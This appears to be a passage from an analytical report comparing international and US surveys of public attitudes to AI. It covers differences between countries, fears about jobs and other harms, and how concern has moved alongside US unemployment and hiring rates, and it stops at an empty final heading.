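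- YouGov questioned its opt-in panels in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States.
- Gallup published results for 37 countries in September 2026. It asks about AI through its World Poll, which interviews random samples by telephone or in person. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, explain that uneven awareness makes it hard to write questions that suit every country. Some of the published results cover only adults who are aware of AI.
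- The International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration of national research institutes, put common questions to about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. Fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some people answered when chatbots were new and others when they were commonplace.

Indonesia shows how much the survey method can matter. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), more than 80% of Indonesian respondents in the Ipsos survey said AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years. When Pew interviewed Indonesians at home in 2025, 43% had heard nothing at all about AI. An online panel can contain very few people who have heard nothing about AI.

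### Where opinion improved and where it worsened

Attitudes to AI did not become more negative everywhere. Across the countries Ipsos surveyed, the average share of people who thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The share has risen sharply since 2022 in Germany and France, which were both sceptical then. The bias of Ipsos's samples in poorer countries does not explain those two rises, because Germany and France are rich countries where online panels resemble the population fairly well.

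In the same survey, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous also grew, reaching 52% in 2025. People can come to find a technology both more useful and more unsettling, and Ipsos lets them agree with each statement.

By contrast, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), which covers Pew's most recent survey, reports growing concern in some of 37 countries, including Hungary. The United States is therefore not the only country to have become more worried, but the timing differs. Ipsos recorded improving attitudes in Germany and France during the same years that American concern jumped and stayed high.

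### Which countries are most negative

Pew's 2025 survey gives the best comparison of levels, because it used random samples and the concern question everywhere. These are the results for 12 of the 25 countries, in per cent:

| Country | More concerned | More excited | Heard a lot about AI | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 10 | 47 | 44 |
| Italy | 50 | 12 | 45 | 37 |
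| Australia | 49 | 13 | 44 | 65 |
| Brazil | 48 | 10 | 22 | 36 |
| Greece | 47 | 10 | 34 | 22 |
| Canada | 45 | 9 | 41 | 64 |
| Britain | 39 | 13 | 41 | 57 |
| Germany | 29 | 17 | 51 | 70 |
| Japan | 28 | 16 | 53 | 41 |
| Israel | 21 | 29 | 36 | 72 |
| India | 19 | 16 | 14 | 89 |
| South Korea | 16 | 22 | 21 | 55 |
| Median of all 25 | 34 | 16 | 34 | 55 |

The United States ranks at the top for concern about AI because its young adults are unusually concerned. In most countries older people are much more concerned than the young. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. In the United States the figures were 54% and 47%. People aged 50 and over were more concerned in Brazil, Greece, Italy and Australia than in the United States. But among countries with a significant age gap, the United States had the most concerned young adults,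 followed by Australia at 42%.

YouGov describes the pattern as a divide between English-speaking countries and western Europe. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 25% to 28% of people expected AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain. In the English-speaking countries, 31% to 36% expected the reverse, compared with 14% to 27% in the European ones.

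Pew's figures only partly support this. The United States, Australia and Canada are near the top for concern, but Britain has the same share of concerned people as Spain (39%), and Italy has the same share as the United States. Italians seem much more positive in YouGov's survey, where those who thought AI good for creative culture outnumbered those who thought it bad by 17 points. The most likely reason is the difference in samples. Pew interviewed Italians by telephone and found that 58% of those aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, while YouGov's panel consists of people who choose to answer surveys online. Weighting can correct the share of pensioners in an online panel, but it can't add pensioners who are uncomfortable on the internet.

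Language itself is probably not the cause. English is also an official language in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and India, and the concerned share was below the median in all four.

*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found positive feelings about AI to be more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, by contrast, more people were concerned than excited in 23 of 25 countries. The surveys covered different sets of countries, but their results probably differ mainly because Pew asks about AI's increasing use, which can worry even people who feel positive about AI.

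Chalfant adds that in 25 of Gallup's countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Counting only those adults leaves out a large part of the population in a country like Kenya, where Pew found that 49% had heard nothing about AI, and the people who are counted are likely to be younger and better educated. Gallup and Pew agree about the West, though. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) singles out Western countries for their high levels of worry.

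### Testing the explanations for country differences

**Income.** People in richer countries are somewhat more worried about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, an average of 36% were mainly concerned across the 16 high-income countries, compared with 32% across the nine middle-income ones. But more than half of this gap exists because more people in the middle-income countries gave no answer. About a quarter of respondents in India, and a fifth in both Nigeria and Turkey, did not choose any of the three options. Among people who answered, the averages are 37% and 35%. The high-income countries differ far more among themselves, from 16% in South Korea to 50% in Italy and the United States.

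The gap between countries may be widening. Lippert reports that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries in 2026, and Southern (2026) notes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people there were also more likely to expect job losses. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a growing divide in a 15-country poll by the research firm Public First, with fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs especially acute in advanced economies. Income may matter because it reflects the kind of work people do, and a chatbot that drafts reports threatens office workers more directly than farmers.

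People in richer countries have generally heard more about AI. Poushter and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.81 between a country's output per person and the share of people who have heard a lot about AI. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The correlation between awareness and concern is much weaker, at about 0.36 when calculated from the published percentages for all 25 countries. With so few countries, chance could produce a figure of that size. Germany and Japan are among the countries where most people have heard a lot about AI, yet both are less concerned than the median country. Brazilians have heard little about AI but are among the most concerned.

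Within countries, people who have heard a lot about AI tend to be more excited about it, the opposite of the weak relation across countries. The two patterns are compatible because a well-informed German may be keener on AI than her neighbour even though both live in a country where the news about AI is mostly bad. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) similarly reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

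**Trust in government to regulate AI** is the explanation that best fits the data. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between trust in one's own country to regulate AI and the share of people who are concerned is about −0.51, which means the two measures share about a quarter of their variation. Greeks have the least trust and are among the most concerned, while Indians have the most trust and are among the least concerned. Without these two countries, the correlation weakens to −0.35.

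Australia, Canada and Japan are exceptions. Australians and Canadians trust their countries to regulate AI but are still very concerned about it, while the Japanese have little trust and little concern. Trust in regulation is also only one part of what people mean by good institutions. Generous unemployment insurance or strong unions might calm fears about AI even in a country where people have a low opinion of the regulators.

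It is also unclear whether trust in regulation makes people less concerned about AI. Within each of 19 countries, people who were excited about AI were more likely than concerned people to trust their country to regulate it. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of excited people and 16% of concerned people did. Confidence in the state may make AI seem less dangerous. But people who see little danger in AI may also think it is easy to regulate, and cheerful people may give positive answers to both questions.

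### How much of the difference lies between countries

Most disagreement about AI is between people who live in the same country. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, used the International Social Survey Programme's data on three matters: worry that AI and other machines will take over many jobs, comfort with driverless cars, and comfort with surgery by robots. They split the variation in the answers into a part between countries and a part within them. The measure is the intraclass correlation,

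variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

and it came to only 5% to 7%.

An intraclass correlation of 6% makes the differences between countries look smaller than they are. For yes-or-no answers, statisticians usually set the variance within countries at 3.29 on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a share *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A correlation of 6% then implies a variance between countries of about 0.21, or a standard deviation of 0.46. If the typical country is at 60%, countries one standard deviation below and above it are at about 49% and 70%. That 21-point gap is large, but knowing which of the two countries a person lived in would still be a poor way to predict that person's answer.

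The share of people worried about jobs averaged about 60% and ranged from roughly 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, with the United States at 68%. The Philippines registered the most concern on all three questions, which is further evidence against the idea that worry about AI is confined to rich countries. Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robot surgeons. Americans were uneasy about driverless cars but close to the average on surgery, so a country's ranking depends partly on which use of AI people are asked about.

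### What the country pattern rules out

The release of ChatGPT may well have started the rise in negative views in the United States, but something that differs between countries must also have shaped how people reacted. People in Germany and France could use much the same products from late 2022 onwards, yet more of them came to see benefits in AI.

Lack of information is also an unlikely cause, since Kenyans and Indians tend to know less about AI than Americans and Australians but are less concerned about it. Hearing a lot about AI does not always make people concerned either, as many Germans and Japanese have done so and remain comparatively calm.

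The same argument applies to the industry's own warnings, at least in their simplest form. The open letters of 2023 made news far beyond the United States, so if the warnings mattered, their effect must have depended on how much attention national media gave them or how much people trusted anyone to deal with the danger.

The differences between countries are weaker evidence of when attitudes changed. Pew's 2025 figures show how high concern was in each of 25 countries but not whether it had risen, and some of the differences may predate ChatGPT. In the United States, 37% of people were already mainly concerned about AI in 2021, a larger share than in most of the 25 countries four years later.

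## What people say worries them: jobs and other harms

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. But most workers do not expect to lose their own jobs, and few people who see high risks in AI give job loss as their main reason.

### Jobs in the country

Fear that AI will reduce the total number of jobs was already high in 2023 and rose in 2026. Gallup asks how AI will affect the number of US jobs over the next ten years. In 2026, 79% of Americans expected fewer jobs, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. Pew asks about the next 20 years, and McClain and Park report that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Only 5% expected more jobs in either year, so most of those who became pessimistic had probably expected little difference or been unsure.

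The latest rise in Gallup's figures was largest among adults under 30 (from 62% to 75%) and people aged 45 to 59 (from 75% to 84%). The share of under-30s who thought AI would increase the number of jobs fell from 14% in 2025 to 5% a year later.

People in other countries have similar expectations. In the nine Western countries YouGov polled in August 2025, 45% to 66% of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, and 6% to 14% expected the reverse. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for an experiment reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In the control group of 3,304, 66% thought AI would reduce employment and 24% thought it would increase it.

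These opinions are less firm than the percentages suggest. Battiston and colleagues also asked people to describe the likely effect of automation and AI on the labour market in their own words, and used a language model to sort the answers. It classed 37% as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic. The other 30% of people did not know or gave an answer that fitted none of these classes. Many of those who pick "fewer jobs" on a questionnaire may therefore have no worked-out view. Few know much about the technology, either. Only 24% chose the right description of how chatbots work from a list of three, fewer than would be expected from guessing.

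### One's own job

Few Americans feared for their own jobs, either before or after concern about AI jumped in 2023. In a December 2022 survey, Pew Research Center (2023) found that 15% of Americans expected AI in workplaces to hurt them personally more than it helped, 16% expected the reverse, 30% expected the help and hurt to balance, and 38% were unsure. More people expected harm than help for workers in general. When Pew reported the jump in August 2023, it also found that few people expected AI to have a significant impact on their own jobs (TechNewsWorld, *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*).

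Later surveys found more worry, though still much less than people feel for the country:

- In a survey published in February 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52% of US workers were worried about the future impact of AI in the workplace, but only 32% thought it would lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run.
- In YouGov's nine countries, 16% to 27% of workers were worried about AI's impact on their current job, including 3% to 9% who were very worried. Between 67% and 80% were not worried.
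- In February and March 2026, 41% of employed Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

These figures do not form a trend, because the questions differ. Annenberg's covers a cut in hours, which is a smaller loss than a dismissal and may seem likely to more people. People's fear for their own jobs may well have grown between 2025 and 2026, as fear about jobs in general did, but the difference in wording could account for much of the gap between YouGov's result and Annenberg's.

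### Why people fear more for the country than for themselves

People can believe without contradiction that AI will reduce the total number of jobs and that their own job is safe. Suppose AI eliminates ten of every 100 jobs and creates four new ones. The total falls by six, but 90 of the 100 workers are right to think their own jobs are safe. A poll that asks whether AI will reduce the number of jobs also doesn't distinguish between people who expect a small loss and people who expect a catastrophic one.

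Part of the gap arises because the questions cover different periods. Gallup and Pew ask about the next ten or 20 years, while questions about one's own job usually concern the present one. When YouGov asked about people's future careers, the worried share rose to 33–36% in the English-speaking countries and 21–28% in the western European ones. Asking about the future made the most difference among the young. At most 31% of adults under 30 in any of the nine countries were worried about their current job, but 40–49% of those in the English-speaking countries were worried about their future career. In the United States, the share of young people who were worried about their careers was 10 points higher than the share who were not. Even when asked about the future, fewer people in every country worried about their own career than expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates.

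Workers' confidence in their own skills probably explains some of the rest. Americans rated AI as worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026. A worker who believes this can feel hard to replace and still expect employers elsewhere to replace people with something cheaper. That confidence is weakening. Over those three years, the share who think AI is worse than people fell by 7 points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. None of these surveys tested the explanation directly by asking workers to rate both their own risk and that of a colleague in the same job.

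People also seem to judge the risks to the country separately from the risks to themselves. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) describes an experiment by Ladreit (2022) in which information about automation's effects on the whole economy changed how much risk people saw for the economy but not for their own occupation. The same gap appears when the question is not about work. *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, by the economist Paul Krugman, cites a Pew survey in which Americans expected AI to be bad rather than good for society by a wide margin, and for themselves by a smaller one. People know their own jobs firsthand, but they have to judge the national economy largely from the news and what others tell them.

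### Do people with more to lose fear AI more?

*Fear of robots at work* (Dekker, Salomons and van der Waal, 2017) tested whether fear follows economic self-interest, using a 2012 survey of 11,206 people in 20 European countries. People in economic positions that robots were more likely to harm were more fearful of robots at work. To some extent, so were people in countries with poor economic conditions or weak protection for employees. The survey covered a single year, so it cannot show whether the same people grow more afraid when their prospects worsen. It also concerned robots, which mainly threatened manual rather than office work.

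American data from before ChatGPT's release show a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) found that in November 2021, 36% of people with a high school education or less were at least somewhat concerned about AI that could do repetitive tasks at work, compared with 12% of people with a postgraduate degree. People with less education are more likely to do such tasks for a living.

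In March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers and job-seekers aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%. It was 56% among people who had not finished high school and 32% among college graduates. By occupation, the average ranged from just above 20% in community and social services to 47% in food preparation.

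The average of 35% is probably too high. In Golin and Rauh's sample, 38% of workers thought they were more likely than not to lose their job to automation. That is hard to reconcile with the 15% of Americans who told Pew later that year that AI would hurt them at work more than help them. The two surveys asked different questions, but they also used different samples. Golin and Rauh used an opt-in panel, and some careless respondents may have passed their attention check. Random answers on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50, so careless respondents could raise the overall average. They could also exaggerate the differences between groups if some groups contain more of them. Oddly, workers under 40 in the top tenth of earners put their risk at nearly 50%, the highest of any earnings group. This may reflect real fear among young professionals, or careless answers to the questions about both income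 and risk.

The study's main purpose was to find out what automation fear does to people's politics. People who are afraid may differ from others in many ways, so Golin and Rauh changed the fear experimentally:

1. Every participant first estimated their own risk.
2. A random half saw nothing further and served as the control group.
3. The other half saw the average risk that workers in their occupation had reported in a 2020 survey, next to their own estimate. Half of these people read that the figure came from expert economists, and the rest that it came from people in similar jobs.
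4. Everyone then answered questions about taxes, benefits, retraining, unions and politics.

The researchers combined the answers on taxes and benefits into an index of support for redistribution. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely people's answers vary. Leaving out the adjustments for age, occupation and other characteristics, the result was roughly

support = constant + 0.87 × own estimate + 0.06 (if shown a figure) + 0.22 × (figure shown − own estimate)

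with risks written as fractions. Take a cook who puts her risk at 20% and then reads that other cooks put theirs at 50%. The formula predicts that her support for redistribution will be 0.06 + 0.22 × 0.30, or about 0.13 standard deviations, higher than that of a similar cook who saw no figure. This is a small effect. Workers who saw a figure at least 50 points above their own estimate moved further. The average income tax rate they favoured was 4 points higher, and they rated their chance of joining or staying in a union 9 points higher. Their plans to retrain or change occupation did not move.

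The weight on a worker's own estimate (0.87) is about four times the weight on the new information (0.22). People may have only partly believed the figure, or much of the link between automation fear and political views may come from something else, such as general insecurity that makes people both fear machines and want a larger welfare state. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also measured what people want from government, not how they feel about AI, so it does not show that personal job fear makes people negative about the technology.

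Battiston and colleagues told people about the country's jobs rather than their own. They randomly assigned participants to read one of three invented political statements about automation and AI, or none. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. These are the effects compared with the control group, in percentage points:

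| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses when giving reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

A story about the national economy was therefore enough to increase demand for political action, although it contained nothing about the reader's own occupation. But the effects are modest. In the control group, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene, and the researchers measured the change within minutes, when people could repeat what they had just read. The demand may also be weak, since nearly 43% of all participants said they would sign an online petition on the subject but only about 3% did so when given the link.

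Self-interest explains general concern about AI less well. Most people aged 65 and over no longer work, yet their concern rose by 16 points in the 2023 jump, as much as that of any age group. They may fear for their children's jobs rather than their own. Political loyalty also seems to affect how much people fear for their own jobs. In Annenberg's survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing work to AI. Their occupations differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the 18-point gap.

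### Worries that do not concern jobs

When people explain their worries in their own words, most of them write about something other than jobs. In 2021, Pew put an open question to the 37% of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI. In June 2025, it asked some of the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason, and Pew Research Center (2025) published the sorted answers of 1,515 people. The categories in this table match only roughly, and the figures are in per cent:

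| Reason | 2021, people more concerned than excited | 2025, people who rated the risks as high |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 19 | 9 |
| Dependence on AI, laziness, less thinking | 7 | 22 |
| False information and errors | 6 | 18 |
| AI too powerful or out of control | 8 | 17 |
| Misuse by people, such as scams | 8 | 11 |
| Loss of human qualities and connection | 12 | about 5 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 16 | 3 |

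Job loss was the most common reason in 2021, but it ranked behind several others in 2025. Pew asked different questions of different groups, so the two columns do not measure a trend. A question about risks "for society" may also make people think of jobs less often than a question about their own concern. Still, the new order fits the change in the AI people had encountered. In 2021, they knew AI as software that recognised faces and tracked them online, and many wrote about privacy. By 2025, they had seen software that writes essays and produces realistic pictures, and more of them wrote about lazy thinking and fakes.

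Far more people say they worry about job loss when a survey includes it in a list of possible harms. According to TechRadar's *Coming for your job?*, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 American adults about several such harms in August 2025, two months after Pew's open question, and 71% were concerned that AI would cause permanent job losses. People readily agree that a harm on a list concerns them, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. Job loss was still not the top concern on this list, according to the full headline of *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025). The list also included political chaos, military uses, electricity consumption and the replacement of personal relationships.

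Answers to open questions also depend on what is asked. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* asked 1,741 American voters in February 2026 how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. About one in five of those who answered wrote about job loss and related economic harm, by far the most common theme. False information and the decline of human skills came next. A question about what will change is more likely to prompt a forecast about the economy than a question about why AI is risky. General fear about jobs had also grown by then, at least among young people.

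Weaker skills and relationships are the worry for which Pew has the most detail. Kennedy and colleagues report what Americans expect AI to do to four human abilities, in per cent:

| Ability | AI will make people worse | AI will make people better |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53 | 16 |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50 | 5 |
| Making difficult decisions | 40 | 19 |
| Solving problems | 38 | 29 |

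Young adults are the most pessimistic about AI's effects on creativity and relationships. Among people under 30, 61% expected AI to make people less creative and 58% expected it to weaken relationships, compared with 42% and 40% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults have also heard more about AI than any other age group, so many may be judging from what they see among friends and classmates. One teacher told Pew that children need to develop curiosity and critical thinking with their own brains, and feared that AI was taking over both.

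The uses of AI that people accept also suggest that they judge it by more than its effect on jobs. About 70% of Americans think AI should play at least a small role in searching for financial crimes or benefit fraud, and 74% think so for weather forecasting, although people earn a living from all of this work. In 2021, more Americans were excited than concerned about AI that could do repetitive tasks at work, by 46% to 26%. People most firmly reject AI in personal matters, even those that few people handle for a living. 66% want it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% want it to play none in advising people about their faith in God.

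False information worries people partly because they doubt their own ability to detect it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people made pictures, videos and text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. The survey also found that 71% would think less of a local candidate if they learned that AI had written a speech they had liked, and 56% would be less confident in what they had learned from a news article if AI had written it.

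*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) found that people's top fear was losing control of AI. The researchers built an interactive website where 330 Americans entered and ranked their own fears and hopes, then compared the answers with interviews that *Time* magazine had published with 100 influential people in AI. The participants saw few benefits in AI, while the influential people saw many and called for regulation. The participants matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, but they came from Prolific, an opt-in panel. Even a random sample of 330 would have a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points, so the study is better evidence of what people fear than of how many people fear it.

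Some of this fear is older than chatbots. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a notable share of the open-ended survey answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films in which machines turn on people. People also rank AI low beside other dangers. When YouGov asked people in its nine countries to pick the three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list, only 9% to 16% included AI or robots, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war.

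### AI that people cannot refuse, and data centres

Some people resent AI because companies give them no choice about it. In Change Research's survey, many of the voters who avoid AI complained that it reaches them anyway, through search engines and built-in features they never asked for. These voters were older than average and leaned Republican, but people of all ages and both parties made the complaint. Krugman argues that employers also push staff to use AI, partly because investors reward companies that adopt it quickly.

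In 2025, Pew found that 57% of Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and only 13% said they had a lot. But this feeling of powerlessness doesn't reliably indicate who has become more negative about AI. It was much more common among people aged 65 and over (74%) than among adults under 30 (42%), yet concern has grown most among young adults since 2023.

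AI features that people could not avoid also came too late to have caused the 2023 jump in concern. Microsoft's office assistant and Google's AI search summaries both appeared after Pew's August survey. They may have kept concern high, but no survey cited here measures how many people are negative about AI mainly because they cannot avoid it.

Widespread opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, is newer still. Annenberg found in early 2026 that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 31% of them strongly, while 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Krugman cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% said they would oppose one in their neighbourhood and 14% said they would support it. Opponents complain that the buildings take up land and use a great deal of electricity and water. Only 14% of Americans told Annenberg that AI would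 have a positive effect on household utility costs.

A person can oppose a data centre without being negative about AI, and few people are negative about AI mainly because of its environmental impact. Only 2% of those who rated its risks as high in June 2025 gave the environment as a reason. Eight months later, dozens of the 1,741 voters in Change Research's survey, still only a few per cent, wrote about water, energy or data centres. Many of them were young women, and concern about water use among young women may partly explain why young adults have become more negative about AI since 2025.

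### How much of the negativity depends on jobs

Many people expect AI to destroy jobs but don't view it negatively overall. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% of Americans expected fewer jobs, but only 39% thought AI did more harm than good, so at least 40% held the first view without the second. They may expect the losses to be small, or the benefits to be worth them.

Americans' views on whether AI does more harm than good have not always moved with their expectations about jobs. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who saw more harm than good in AI fell by 9 points, while the share who expected fewer jobs fell by only 2. Something other than general job fear must have driven most of the 9-point fall. In 2026 the two shares rose by 8 and 6 points respectively, so job fear could account for more of the latest change. Neither Gallup nor Pew has published a comparable figure for job fear from before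 ChatGPT, so the same comparison can't be made for the 2023 jump in concern.

Age groups offer another comparison. This table sets the share who expect fewer jobs over 20 years, from McClain and Park, beside the change in the share who are more concerned than excited:

| Age | Expected fewer jobs in 2024 | Expected fewer jobs in 2026 | Change in job fear | Change in overall concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
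| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | −9 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 0 |

In 2024, people aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect job losses but the most concerned about AI. This is partly because older people are more often unsure what AI will do, as Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* shows. But the more an age group's job fear grew between 2024 and 2026, the more its overall concern grew, so job fear is a plausible reason why young adults have turned against AI since 2024.

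Job fear is unlikely to be the only reason. It grew by 9 points more among adults under 30 than among people aged 50 to 64, while overall concern grew by 25 points more. Even if every additional young person who expected job losses had become mainly concerned because of them, that would explain only about a third of the difference in overall concern. The rest may come from young people who already expected job losses in 2024 and now take them more seriously, or from worries about creativity and relationships, which are also strongest among the young. With only four age groups, the match between job fear and overall concern could also be partly luck.

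Subtracting the people who named job loss as a reason gives a rough estimate of how much negativity would remain if nobody feared for jobs. In 2021, 37% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, and 19% of them named job loss. If none of that 19% would have been mainly concerned without that fear, the concerned share would have been 30%. In 2025, 57% rated AI's risks as high and 9% of them named job loss, so the same calculation gives 52%. These figures probably understate the role of jobs, because someone who writes about laziness or deepfakes may also fear unemployment, and may be negative only because of both worries together. But a person who stopped fearing for jobs might still be negative for another reason. Most of the negativity would probably remain, although less of it among young people.

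Any such estimate assumes that people know why they feel as they do, but they may not. A person may dislike AI first and look for a reason when a pollster asks, and job loss comes to mind easily because it is so familiar. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a single invented speech changed people's explanations more than it changed what they wanted. It raised the share who mentioned job losses by 12 points, but raised the demand for political intervention by only about 7.

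## Why a strong job market did not reassure people

Concern about AI jumped in 2023 even though jobs were plentiful. Concern in the years since is easier to explain. Unemployment stayed low, but by mid-2024 employers were hiring few people, and a worker who lost a job could no longer count on finding another quickly.

### From a tight market to a slow one

The Covid-19 pandemic pushed US unemployment from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April, and the labour force shrank by 8.2 million in the same two months. Unemployment then fell quickly, returning to 3.9% by December 2021, according to the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training's *United States Labor Force Statistics* (2026), which reprints the official monthly figures. It then stayed at or below 4.0% for 30 months. In April 2023 it reached 3.4%, the lowest rate in a series that begins in 1978. That low came in the middle of the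 eight months in which concern about AI jumped.

The job market was also tight by other measures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 0.5 to 0.6 unemployed people for each vacancy throughout 2022, a record low, compared with 4.9 in April 2020. The bureau also put labor force participation at 62.2% in every quarter of 2022 and 62.7% by the third quarter of 2023, so low unemployment did not reflect a wave of people giving up on finding work.

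Hiring weakened gradually. The hiring rate was 4.6% in November 2021, according to the official series reproduced in DBnomics' *All areas*. By the spring of 2023 it was back near its 2019 average of just under 3.9%. In June 2024 it dropped to 3.3%, the lowest since April 2020, and unemployment rose above 4.0% for the first time since November 2021. June 2024 is therefore a reasonable date for the end of the tight market.

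Hiring has not fully recovered since. The hiring rate fell to 3.1% in February 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover*, 2026). It rebounded in March to its highest level since early 2024 (Washington Examiner, *Hiring jumps to highest rate since early 2024*), but fell to 3.2% in April and was 3.4% in October.

It is unusual for hiring to be this slow when unemployment is low. The hiring rate averaged 3.4% in the second half of 2024, when unemployment was 4.1% or 4.2%. It averaged the same in 2013, when unemployment fell from 8.0% to 6.7% and few people would have called the job market strong.

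Employment stayed strong, but pay did not always keep up with prices. In the year to June 2022, consumer prices rose 9.1% and average hourly pay after inflation fell 3.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In December 2022, pay after inflation was still 1.7% lower than a year before. By August 2023 it was 0.5% higher than a year before, and in mid-2024 and mid-2025 it was growing by about 1% a year. In late 2026 it was falling again.

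### Unemployment beside concern about AI

This table shows the job market at the time of each Pew survey alongside the percentage of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI. The 2025 hiring rate comes from *Hires* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

| Survey | Unemployment rate | Hiring rate | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 37 |
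| December 2022 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 38 |
| August 2023 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 52 |
| August 2024 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 50 |
| June 2026 | 4.1 to 4.3 | 3.2 (April) | 52 |

The correlation between unemployment and concern is about 0.4, using 4.2% as the unemployment rate for June 2026. Six surveys are far too few to establish that people worry a little more about AI when unemployment is higher, as this correlation suggests and the moderation hypothesis predicts. With six independent points, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.9, and a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. The positive result also depends on the December 2022 survey, without which the correlation is about −0.15.

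The hiring rate shows a different problem. Its correlation with concern is about −0.85, which passes the threshold. Yet the timing is wrong for a causal link:

- Between November 2021 and December 2022 the hiring rate fell by 0.6 points, and concern rose by one point.
- Over the next eight months it fell by 0.2 points, and concern rose by 14.
- Between August 2023 and spring 2026 it fell by another 0.6 points, and concern did not change.

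Hiring declined for most of the period and concern was higher in the later surveys, so the two are bound to correlate. Anything else that declined between 2021 and 2026 would correlate with concern too. The 0.81 threshold also assumes independent observations, but successive values of a trending series are not independent.

The table rules out a worsening job market as the cause of the jump in concern. Unemployment rose by only 0.2 points between December 2022 and August 2023, a change too small to distinguish from sampling error in the household survey.

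### How unemployment can stay low when hiring is weak

Unemployment depends on how fast people become unemployed as well as on how fast they find work. Suppose that each month a share *s* of employed people become unemployed and a share *f* of unemployed people find a job. The unemployment rate is steady when the two flows are equal, which happens at

unemployment rate = *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

If 1.5% of workers become unemployed each month and 36% of the unemployed find work, the rate is 4%. If both shares halve, to 0.75% and 18%, it is still 4%. But the average search now lasts about five and a half months instead of just under three. (The formula leaves out people who enter or leave the labour force.)

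US employment grew in early 2026 even though hiring had fallen, because departures had fallen even faster, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-advertising website. In April, hires equalled 3.2% of employment and departures 3.1%. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, was among those who described the market as "low-fire, low-hire", according to the Washington Examiner's *Private-sector hiring drops to lowest rate since 2011*.

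Long job searches became more common. In February 2025, 1.46 million people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, about 21% of the unemployed. By October 2026 the number had risen to 1.96 million, or 28%, even though the unemployment rate was slightly lower.

After mid-2024, losing a job was less likely than usual but more costly. The moderation hypothesis does not clearly predict that such a market would reassure anyone, and people looking for a first job had reason to be more afraid. Only the 2023 jump seriously challenges the hypothesis.

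### Was the job market of late 2026 strong?

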